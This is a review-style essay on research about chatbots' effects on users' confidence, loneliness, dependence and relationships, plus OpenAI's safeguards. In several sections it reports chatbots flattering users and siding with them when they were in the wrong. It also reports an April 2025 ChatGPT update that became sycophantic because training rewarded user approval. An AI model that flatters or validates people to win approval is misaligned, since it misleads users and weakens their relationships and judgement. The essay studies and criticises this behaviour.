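The test has serious weaknesses. A second person labelled only ten of the replies, and the two raters agreed moderately. Newer models have replaced the ones tested. Most importantly, every question described a tiny risk, so a chatbot that told everybody not to worry would have scored very well. To judge a chatbot fairly, researchers would need to mix harmless cases with dangerous ones.

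Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the same symptom and ten of them need urgent care. A cautious chatbot sends 300 to a doctor, including all ten. A less cautious one sends 50, including seven of the ten. The cautious chatbot catches three more urgent cases but causes 247 more needless visits. For most people that may be worthwhile, since a needless visit takes an afternoon and a missed emergency can kill. But the cautious chatbot gives a false alarm to about 29% of people who don't need urgent care, so someone with health anxiety who asks a similar question every week would get about 15 false alarms a year.

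Guo and colleagues accept that people with OCD should avoid seeking reassurance from chatbots, but they object to making users solely responsible for this, since many have no diagnosis. They also reject the idea that chatbots must choose between protecting most people and protecting anxious ones. A chatbot that could tell the two groups apart, for example from how someone phrases a question, could make fewer mistakes with both. This is right in principle, but an anxious person can also have a real emergency, so a chatbot that discounts fears because they sound anxious would sometimes be dangerously wrong.

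### What another person meant

People often ask a chatbot about another person's feelings because they don't want to ask that person, who is usually the best source. Hailey, the Canadian patient in Armstrong's case report, uploaded messages from men she was dating and asked ChatGPT, "What does he mean by this?" She sometimes ran several scenarios through it. After conflicts with friends or coworkers, she entered the conversation and asked how things would turn out. She also once asked why a song was making her cry.

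ChatGPT could tell Hailey how people commonly use a phrase, or suggest a reading she had missed, but with only the screenshots it couldn't tell her what this man felt.

Hailey also used ChatGPT to list the pros and cons of major decisions, get advice on salary questions and find out what people usually wear to a formal event. ChatGPT could answer the question about clothes in one reply, but it couldn't settle her questions about getting into graduate school, because only the admissions staff could decide that.

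Over two years she came to treat ChatGPT as an authority on how others would see her. She used it for about 90% of her professional emails and repeatedly revised their tone, asking, "How about now?" Some replies opened with a warning that she would find them hard to read. This made them seem more honest to her, though a chatbot can add such a warning whether or not the reply is right. As a student she had written essays in a few hours and taken pride in them, but now she stared at the screen. In therapy she concluded that she had lost confidence more than skill.

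Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup or while applying to graduate school, but not to choose gifts or plan a birthday, where she trusted her own judgement. In this single case, the contrast suggests that doubt drove her use. It is much less clear whether her use then deepened the doubt, because a breakup or graduate school applications could lower anyone's confidence.

The case also doesn't show how common the pattern is. It came to light because Hailey told her therapist that she feared becoming dependent, and someone with the same fear who was not in therapy would have left no record. Armstrong suggests asking patients to log their use of AI and their thoughts at the time. Logs from enough patients could show whether confidence tends to drop before or after people turn to a chatbot.

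### Agreeable replies about conflicts

When someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot, the other party isn't there to object. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models took the user's side across 11,587 questions and statements. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

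A third set of statements described lying, forgery and other harmful acts. The researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the models endorsed the user in 47% of these. For a typical model, only 1,432 of 6,560 replies were clear enough to count, so clear approval made up roughly a tenth of all replies to harmful statements.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being at fault in a conflict from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that either supported or challenged them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

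| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after agreement compared with criticism | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a firm opinion. The half-point drop in willingness to repair the relationship is modest, but it came from one short chat. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Agreeable replies were also much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

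Participants rated agreeable replies as better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. Asking a chatbot for an outside opinion may therefore make someone more confident in the opinion they already had.

The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't separate how much agreement hardened people's views from how much criticism softened them. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Someone whose partner had treated them badly might have correctly believed they were in the right, and an apology from them would be no improvement. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outsiders had judged the user to be wrong, but people may give up an imagined position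 more easily than a real one.

Knowing that a reply comes from an AI, or that the AI is sycophantic, doesn't seem to help people much. Labelling a reply as AI-generated lowered people's trust in it but not its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested stronger warnings on 2,800 people who discussed a dispute with a sycophantic model. They saw either no label, a reminder that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning with a description of the harm. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Sycophantic replies may also affect how much effort people expect a talk with a friend to take, according to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

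### Following a chatbot's advice

Chatbots often give advice that sounds good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, overall and for warmth and effectiveness. Researchers have to find out what happens after people receive such advice to learn whether it helps them.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and some had ties to the company Limbic AI. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o. The researchers set up the model in eight ways, varying how strongly its instructions stressed safety,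 whether its advice was specific or general, and whether it had access to the participant's answers. A control group discussed hobbies with the same model. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other variations made no clear difference. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

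These figures are self-reported, and it is easier to say one followed advice than to follow it. Even in the hobby group, whose chats were meant to be casual, more than half reported following advice. The two groups also received different advice. Trying a new recipe is hard to compare with asking for a pay rise, so the 16-point gap does not measure how persuasive GPT-4o is about personal matters. People also do not accept whatever a chatbot recommends. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

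Following the advice did not leave people better off than the hobby group. Right after the chat, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09 points) on a combined measure of wellbeing. After two to three weeks the difference was 0.02 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so any lasting effect in either direction was probably small. People who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

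The advice also caused little visible harm. In each group, 6% to 8% of people developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no real difference between groups. A filter checked every message and blocked harmful ones. Without it, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The result therefore applies to single conversations with a filtered chatbot, not to someone like Hailey, who asks several times a day.

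Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than a friend's advice or no advice. Wellbeing after three weeks is also a poor test of some decisions. Someone who leaves a miserable job may feel worse for a month but be glad a year later, and someone who follows advice to avoid a hard conversation may feel better at once but later regret it.

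## Reliance on the chatbot and contact with other people

Displacement means that chatbot use replaces contact with other people. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job may no longer feel the need to ask a friend. One such choice hardly matters, but hundreds could change how often a person talks to anyone. Displacement could happen in two ways, one of which doesn't involve emotional conversations.

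### How a chatbot could take the place of people

Shi and colleagues call the first process path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. A good conversation raises a person's opinion of what a chatbot can do, so they are more likely to choose it next time. Suppose Nadia, who began by asking ChatGPT to soften an angry email, expects 6 points of benefit from talking to her partner and 4 from talking to ChatGPT. The first exchange gives her 7, so she turns to ChatGPT the next time she has a bad day.

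She also stops learning about her partner. People mostly revise their beliefs about the options they try, so even if a talk with him that evening would have been worth 8, her low estimate of him could last for years. Shi and colleagues think that a chatbot's constant availability makes returning to people seem harder. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations adds to this, because Nadia would have to explain everything to a friend from the beginning. The process could also reverse, since a useless answer on an important night should lower her opinion of ChatGPT and send her back to her partner.

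In the second process, a chatbot replaces small requests to other people. Tom, another invented user, used to phone his mother for recipes and ask a colleague about spreadsheet formulas. ChatGPT answers faster, but his mother would also have asked about his knee, and the colleague might have suggested lunch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that a chatbot can remove this kind of contact even when nobody uses it for company. If so, displacement could affect far more people than the minority who confide in a chatbot. But Tom might spend the time he saves with his mother, so reasoning alone can't show whether he ends up with more company or less.

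### Reliance, emotional dependence and problematic use

A person can use a chatbot all day without being harmed, so researchers try to measure heavy use and harm separately. The statements below quote or paraphrase questionnaires in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

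| Concept | What it means | Statement that would count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Regularly depending on a chatbot for something | I use it "because it helps me to accomplish tasks more quickly" |
| Emotional dependence | Needing a chatbot in order to feel all right | I would be distressed if its voice or personality changed |
| Problematic use | Struggling to control use, or use that disrupts daily life | I lose sleep because I use it too much |

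Problematic use and dependence overlap. When Suh and colleagues adapted a problematic-use scale, they left out an item about feeling anxious and irritable without access because their dependence questionnaire already covered that symptom.

Their version has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Some of the statements describe clear harm, such as losing interest in activities the person used to enjoy, or hiding their use from family. Others could apply to anybody who has found a useful new tool. Suppose Priya has just started a demanding job. She strongly agrees that she spends more and more time with a chatbot, becomes fully absorbed in it and turns to it when she feels helpless or anxious, but she strongly disagrees with the other seven statements:

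Priya's score = (3 × 5 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10 = 2.2

That score would put her in the top fifth of the 114 American adults whom Suh and colleagues surveyed, although she sleeps well, hides nothing and still sees her friends. Scoring higher than most people is therefore not enough to show that someone has a problem.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The participants held 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one a day each. The researchers tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence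 on the chatbot and problematic use.

Neither the assigned mode nor the assigned topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The second finding is much weaker evidence about cause than the first. Participants were randomly assigned to text or voice, but they chose how long to keep talking after meeting the study's requirements. A recent separation, for example, could therefore explain both long conversations and loneliness.

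Phang and colleagues, who summarise the same trial, report that voice was associated with better emotional wellbeing after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment weakens the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. If speaking is easier than typing, 20 minutes of speech may be an ordinary session, while 20 minutes of typing may be a sign that somebody is upset. Text users would then tend to be more upset than voice users who spent the same time on the chatbot, and voice could look better even if it had no effect.

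The lack of a significant effect also doesn't rule out a small one. Based on the same calculation as in the French trial's registration, the trial's roughly 330 people per topic were enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two topics. It would probably have missed a difference half that size.

The trial's main limitation on the question of displacement is that everyone in it used ChatGPT. If a month of daily conversations made all nine groups equally lonelier, comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. The trial can help researchers judge which kinds of ChatGPT use are better or worse, but not whether people would have been better off without it. Four of the researchers also worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

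### What ChatGPT's logs and users add

For the accompanying analysis, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection, among other things. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, because they expected it to encourage emotional use more than typing does. They compared a random sample of people who used the feature with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day of the study.

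Power users showed more of nearly every kind of emotional cue. As in the trial, the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, and the same problem of interpretation applies.

In November 2024, the researchers also ran a short survey of users and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from ordinary voice users and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also said they would be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed. The respondents may differ from most users of the voice feature, because the survey was an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website and the feature had at first been available only on phones.

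In an earlier analysis of about 400,000 conversations, most kinds of emotional cue appeared three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. These logs alone can't show whether voice makes people emotionally dependent. The trial could test this because it assigned people to voice or text at random, and it found that voice users were not significantly more dependent than text users. People who already have something personal to discuss may prefer to say it aloud, which could explain the difference in the logs.

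### Whom people want to confide in

The trial also asked participants, at the start and the end, whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Shi and colleagues later analysed the answers and found that, among participants given personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. It is unclear from their wording whether these are relative changes or percentage points, but *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a follow-up by mostly the same team, gives the underlying shares and labels the changes as percentage points.

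| Assigned topic | Preferred AI, day 1 | Preferred AI, day 28 | Change in preference for AI | Change in preference for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points | Little change |

The personal group rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, which is an increase of 11.6 percentage points, or about 37% in relative terms. Readers who take the headline figure of 11.6% as a relative increase will underestimate the change, since that would have brought the group to only 35.3%.

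Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a survey of people who already confide in chatbots. At the end of the study, the odds of preferring a human were 44% lower in the personal group than in the non-personal group, after the researchers adjusted for initial preference for AI and for whether people used voice or text. The equivalent difference between the open-ended and non-personal groups could have been due to chance. People who talked to ChatGPT every day about non-personal topics did not come to prefer it as a confidant, so Shi and colleagues go too far when they describe the shift as a feature of "ordinary exposure" to AI.

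The groups already differed on day 1. Preference for AI was 11.4 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group, a gap that chance would rarely produce with about 330 people in each. Some people may have answered after learning which topic they would discuss. The imbalance is unlikely to have created the result, because a chance gap would normally shrink by the second survey and this one more than doubled.

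It is less clear whether the changed preferences affected participants' social lives. In the same trial, conversation topic had no significant effect on how much people socialised. Some participants may have come to see ChatGPT as a good confidant without yet seeing less of their friends, or 28 days may have been too short for changed preferences to affect behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to check whom participants contacted the next time something went wrong.

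Shi, Fang and colleagues also ran three shorter experiments with 1,951 people. Participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly gave them either that partner or the other one. People rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI in the future, including those who had first chosen a human. This fits the first step of path dependence, in which contact with a chatbot changes beliefs about it, and suggests that the conversation need not be better than one with a person to have that effect.

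*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), an earlier study by Suh and colleagues, found a similar change in feelings but no measurable increase in self-reported dependence. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. Among the active users, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and the sense that AI has empathy rose by 26 points.

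In the 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano, a companion chatbot was clearly less habit-forming than word games, which is another reason not to assume that exposure creates a habit. After the trial, 62% of the people assigned to word games kept playing them, while only 22% of those assigned to the chatbot kept using it. By the follow-up, 26 of 65 were still playing and 6 of 65 were still chatting. The participants had not sought out a companion, so this is weak evidence about people who do.

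### Agreeable advice and the effort of talking to people

A chatbot might also change preferences by making human conversation seem worse in comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. People with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. They chose from 16 prompts about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. Every week, the researchers asked how much people preferred AI to humans for personal advice.

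The title gives the main conclusion, that human contact came to seem harder work and less rewarding. This would strengthen the first process. Nadia's opinion of ChatGPT could rise while her opinion of her partner fell, even though his behavior hadn't changed.

The design answers two objections to the MIT and OpenAI trial, because it has a group without AI and it varies how agreeable the chatbot is. But the group without AI had no task between the first and last surveys, and thinking about a difficult friendship 12 times in three weeks could affect how someone sees their friends even without a chatbot. Comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one avoids this problem, since both groups discussed the same kinds of dilemma. The prompts also invited people to defend questionable choices, which is when a friend's honest opinion is least welcome, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

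### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, paid 625 Americans to temporarily stop using AI assistants. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

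This design suits the second process because taking a chatbot away from a long-term user might show what it had replaced. Tom's habits changed over years of using ChatGPT, so giving a chatbot to a new user for a month might not reproduce those changes.

Zhao and colleagues compared how much each group changed, not just how lonely each was at the end:

effect = (during − before, two-week group) − (during − before, one-day group)

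Suppose both groups begin with an average loneliness score of 46, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two-week group falls to 43 and the one-day group to 44:

effect = (43 − 46) − (44 − 46) = −3 − (−2) = −1 point

Dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.10. The whole three-point fall can't be credited to the break from AI, because the one-day group's score fell by two points while its members used AI almost as usual. People may feel less lonely because researchers keep asking how they are, as seems to have happened in the week-long study of the companion Jessie.

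These scores are invented, but the estimate from the experiment was also −0.10:

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

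Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socialising, but the average difference over the two weeks was not significant. The difference did grow significantly from day to day, as we might expect if people took a while to find other company.

The effect on loneliness is small. If the standard deviation on the three-item loneliness questionnaire is 2 points, the effect would be equivalent to one person in five moving from "often" to "some of the time" on a single item. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, so the true effect may well be smaller than their estimate. Studies with limited precision are more likely to reach statistical significance when they overestimate an effect.

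Even so, the French trial and this one had consistent results. Loneliness rose slightly among people asked to start daily personal conversations with AI and fell slightly among people asked to stop using AI.

### What could explain the Stanford result

The groups were paid different amounts. Participants earned up to $22.25 for completing the surveys. Those who gave up AI for two weeks received another $80, while those who gave it up for one day received another $5.71. People who are paid to give something up may feel pleased with themselves for doing it, and may guess that the researchers hope their social lives have improved. If this had made their answers more positive overall, their reported mood should also have improved, but it did not. An expectation specifically about social life could still have affected the results.

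More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), probably because the one-day group stood to earn much less by staying. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly those with busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for differences between people who stayed and people who left, but reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

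A third possibility is that any break from a screen would have helped. In their written comments, 9.2% of the two-week group mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions from their devices. A comparison group that gave up another website, such as a news site, for two weeks could have tested this possibility.

Participants mostly used AI for work and other practical tasks, which makes the result more surprising and more relevant to the second process. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations they shared. A break from confiding in ChatGPT therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the effect. It could still explain some of it, because only 126 of the 625 participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. A separate result for those 126 would test this more directly,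 but it would be very imprecise with so few people.

Some comments describe the second process, with people asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. But only 7.7% of comments mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking more contact in general, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Small requests like these may matter without people noticing, or they may explain only a small part of the result.

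Other findings fit less well with the idea that ChatGPT displaces contact with other people. If it does, people who use it for hours a day should gain most from stopping, but the effect did not vary with daily use. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, but people who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

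Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is puzzling if AI use causes loneliness, because the loneliness should have returned when people could use AI again. Perhaps people had revived friendships during the break and kept them going. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the one-day group, but there was no clear difference between the groups in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared. Only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group responded at this point, so dropout could have affected this estimate even more than the earlier one.

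The lack of change in mood is less surprising. Zhao and colleagues note that the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and another by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues over a similar period, also found limited evidence of changes in wellbeing. A person can see slightly more of their friends without feeling noticeably happier within two weeks, particularly if they also have to do tasks such as spreadsheets without the chatbot's help.

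The results apply to people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for company every night might have refused that offer, and might have felt lonelier without the chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that practical AI use can slightly reduce contact between people, but poor evidence about what would happen if lonely users lost a chatbot they confide in.

### Who develops problematic use

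Suh and colleagues looked for early signs of problematic use by following up participants from the five-week study of attachment. When that study ended in August 2024, participants reported why they used AI: to get things done, for entertainment, for company, or to escape stress and problems. A year later, 114 of the original 149 completed the problematic-use questionnaire.

Few people had serious problems. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the neutral midpoint of 3. People who had reported stronger motives of any kind tended to score higher a year later, by about 0.37 points for each standard deviation in overall motivation. Practical motives also predicted a higher score, by 0.20 points, so people who had wanted a chatbot mainly for tasks could have problems too.

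Suh and colleagues estimated that what people used AI for at the follow-up accounted for more of the link between earlier motives and later problems than how often they used it. For social motives, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link, while frequency accounted for 22%. For practical motives, the figures were 94% and 39%, which can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate models. These percentages are unstable with only 114 people, but emotional use accounted for more of the link than frequency did for every motive.

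The researchers interpret this as a sign that risk lies in drift towards emotional use. However, they asked about emotional use only at the follow-up, when they also measured problematic use, so their data can't show which came first. Some people may have started with tasks, moved on to emotional use and then lost control of their use. Others may have used AI for their feelings from the start, or turned to it for comfort because their lives were already going badly. One of the questionnaire's ten signs of problematic use is turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which builds in some connection with emotional use. The connection remained when Suh and colleagues removed that item.

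Loneliness before the original study did not predict problematic use at the follow-up (correlation 0.03). Loneliness at the follow-up was correlated with problematic use (0.29), but this doesn't establish whether either led to the other. Age was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted problematic use. Older participants scored higher, contrary to the usual worry about young people. With nine characteristics and 114 people, the study could easily have missed other predictors.

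The people who did not return for the follow-up were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% compared with 47%). The study therefore probably lost some of the people most at risk.

Being asked to use AI for emotional conversations in 2024 had no clear effect a year later. People who were asked to do so scored 1.68 for problematic use, compared with 1.52 in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were also lonelier, at 6.38 against 5.60 on a scale from 3 to 9. The difference in loneliness was statistically significant by itself, but not after the researchers corrected for testing eight outcomes. A larger study should test whether this difference is real, because short trials can't detect lasting harm of this kind.

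### Grief after an update

Another sign of emotional dependence is how people react when a chatbot changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts in Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT. The researchers compared the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model it replaced.

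Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common in both. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

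The ChatGPT figures show that people can grieve for a product sold for everyday tasks. The man in the Data & Society study, for example, felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" his romantic persona. However, the 13-point rise is not an estimate of how many people were grieving, because a complaint that a new model writes worse code also counts as a negative post. People who post in these communities also tend to be unusually keen users, and the language in a post is not enough to diagnose the person who wrote it.

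De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security. He thinks the danger is that a company can take that security away. Nadia's partner might also leave her, but his personality is unlikely to change overnight, whereas a company can change a chatbot's personality for all its users at once.

### Whether to call it addiction

Problematic-use scales borrow most of their statements from research on addiction to gaming and the internet, which drew on criteria for substance use disorders. *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, a paper cited by Suh and colleagues, rejects the conclusion that a high score means somebody is addicted to ChatGPT. It argues that intensive use should count as a disorder only with clear evidence of lost control, distress, negative consequences and impaired daily functioning.

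By that standard, the evidence so far is thin. Heavy ChatGPT users in the MIT and OpenAI trial reported more dependence, but the trial did not show that ChatGPT caused it. Most people in the one-year study disagreed with statements describing problems, and the researchers did not diagnose anyone. Grief after an update shows that a chatbot mattered to someone, but not that they were unable to control their use of it.

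The Stanford experiment offers a little direct evidence about whether people can control their use. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the experiment, 214 (81%) avoided AI assistants for the full two weeks. The $80 payment surely helped, and people who doubted that they could stop had little reason to sign up. Researchers could learn more about loss of control by recruiting people who have tried and failed to cut down and recording, as they try again, how often they return to the chatbot, what they were doing just before, and whether anyone else was available to talk to.

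## What developers, professional bodies and lawmakers have tried

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

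OpenAI had not intended to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. During training, a model writes replies, which are scored using several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The model then becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An invented example shows how this can change a model. Nadia asks whether her partner is being unfair. A reply that also considers his side scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a reply that simply agrees with her scores 6 and 9. If user approval makes up 10% of the total, the balanced reply scores higher overall, at 7.6 to 6.3. If it makes up 40%, the agreeable reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.4. OpenAI believes that the new user-approval signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone,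 together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval was a poor safeguard, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also preferred agreeable replies. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when test results are good.

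### OpenAI's estimates and new replies

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble and described how the company had changed ChatGPT's replies to them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing model answers and rating replies.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Acceptable replies in hard test conversations, older and newer GPT-5 | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
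|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it detects them can greatly affect the estimates. The categories also overlap, so the three shares can't be added to get a total.

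OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in everyday use, but it wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and measured the result itself. The clinicians found smaller improvements, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the older GPT-5. They agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures describe replies, so they don't show whether anyone was safer or less lonely afterwards.

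OpenAI gives an example of a new reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. It then asks why talking to AI feels easier. Answering might help the user understand what they are avoiding, but in the Data & Society study, questions at the end of replies kept participants talking late into the night.

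### Break reminders and trusted contacts

ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The announcement gives no figures on how many people stop. A reminder that appears only in long sessions would miss someone like Nadia if she types for 20 minutes every night. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and her nightly use would count as a success by that measure.

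The same announcement said ChatGPT should stop giving direct answers to high-stakes personal questions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and instead ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. This may protect people from bad advice, though a list of pros and cons did little for Hailey's confidence in her own judgement.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a way to involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

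1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes nothing that the user wrote.

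This is more promising than showing a phone number, because suggestions to contact a friend were associated with more contact than suggestions to seek professional help. OpenAI worked on the feature with the American Psychological Association, whose chief executive, Arthur Evans, says that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out during a crisis. However, the feature helps only people who have someone to nominate and set it up before they need it. People who confide in a chatbot because it can't tell anyone may leave the feature off or stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

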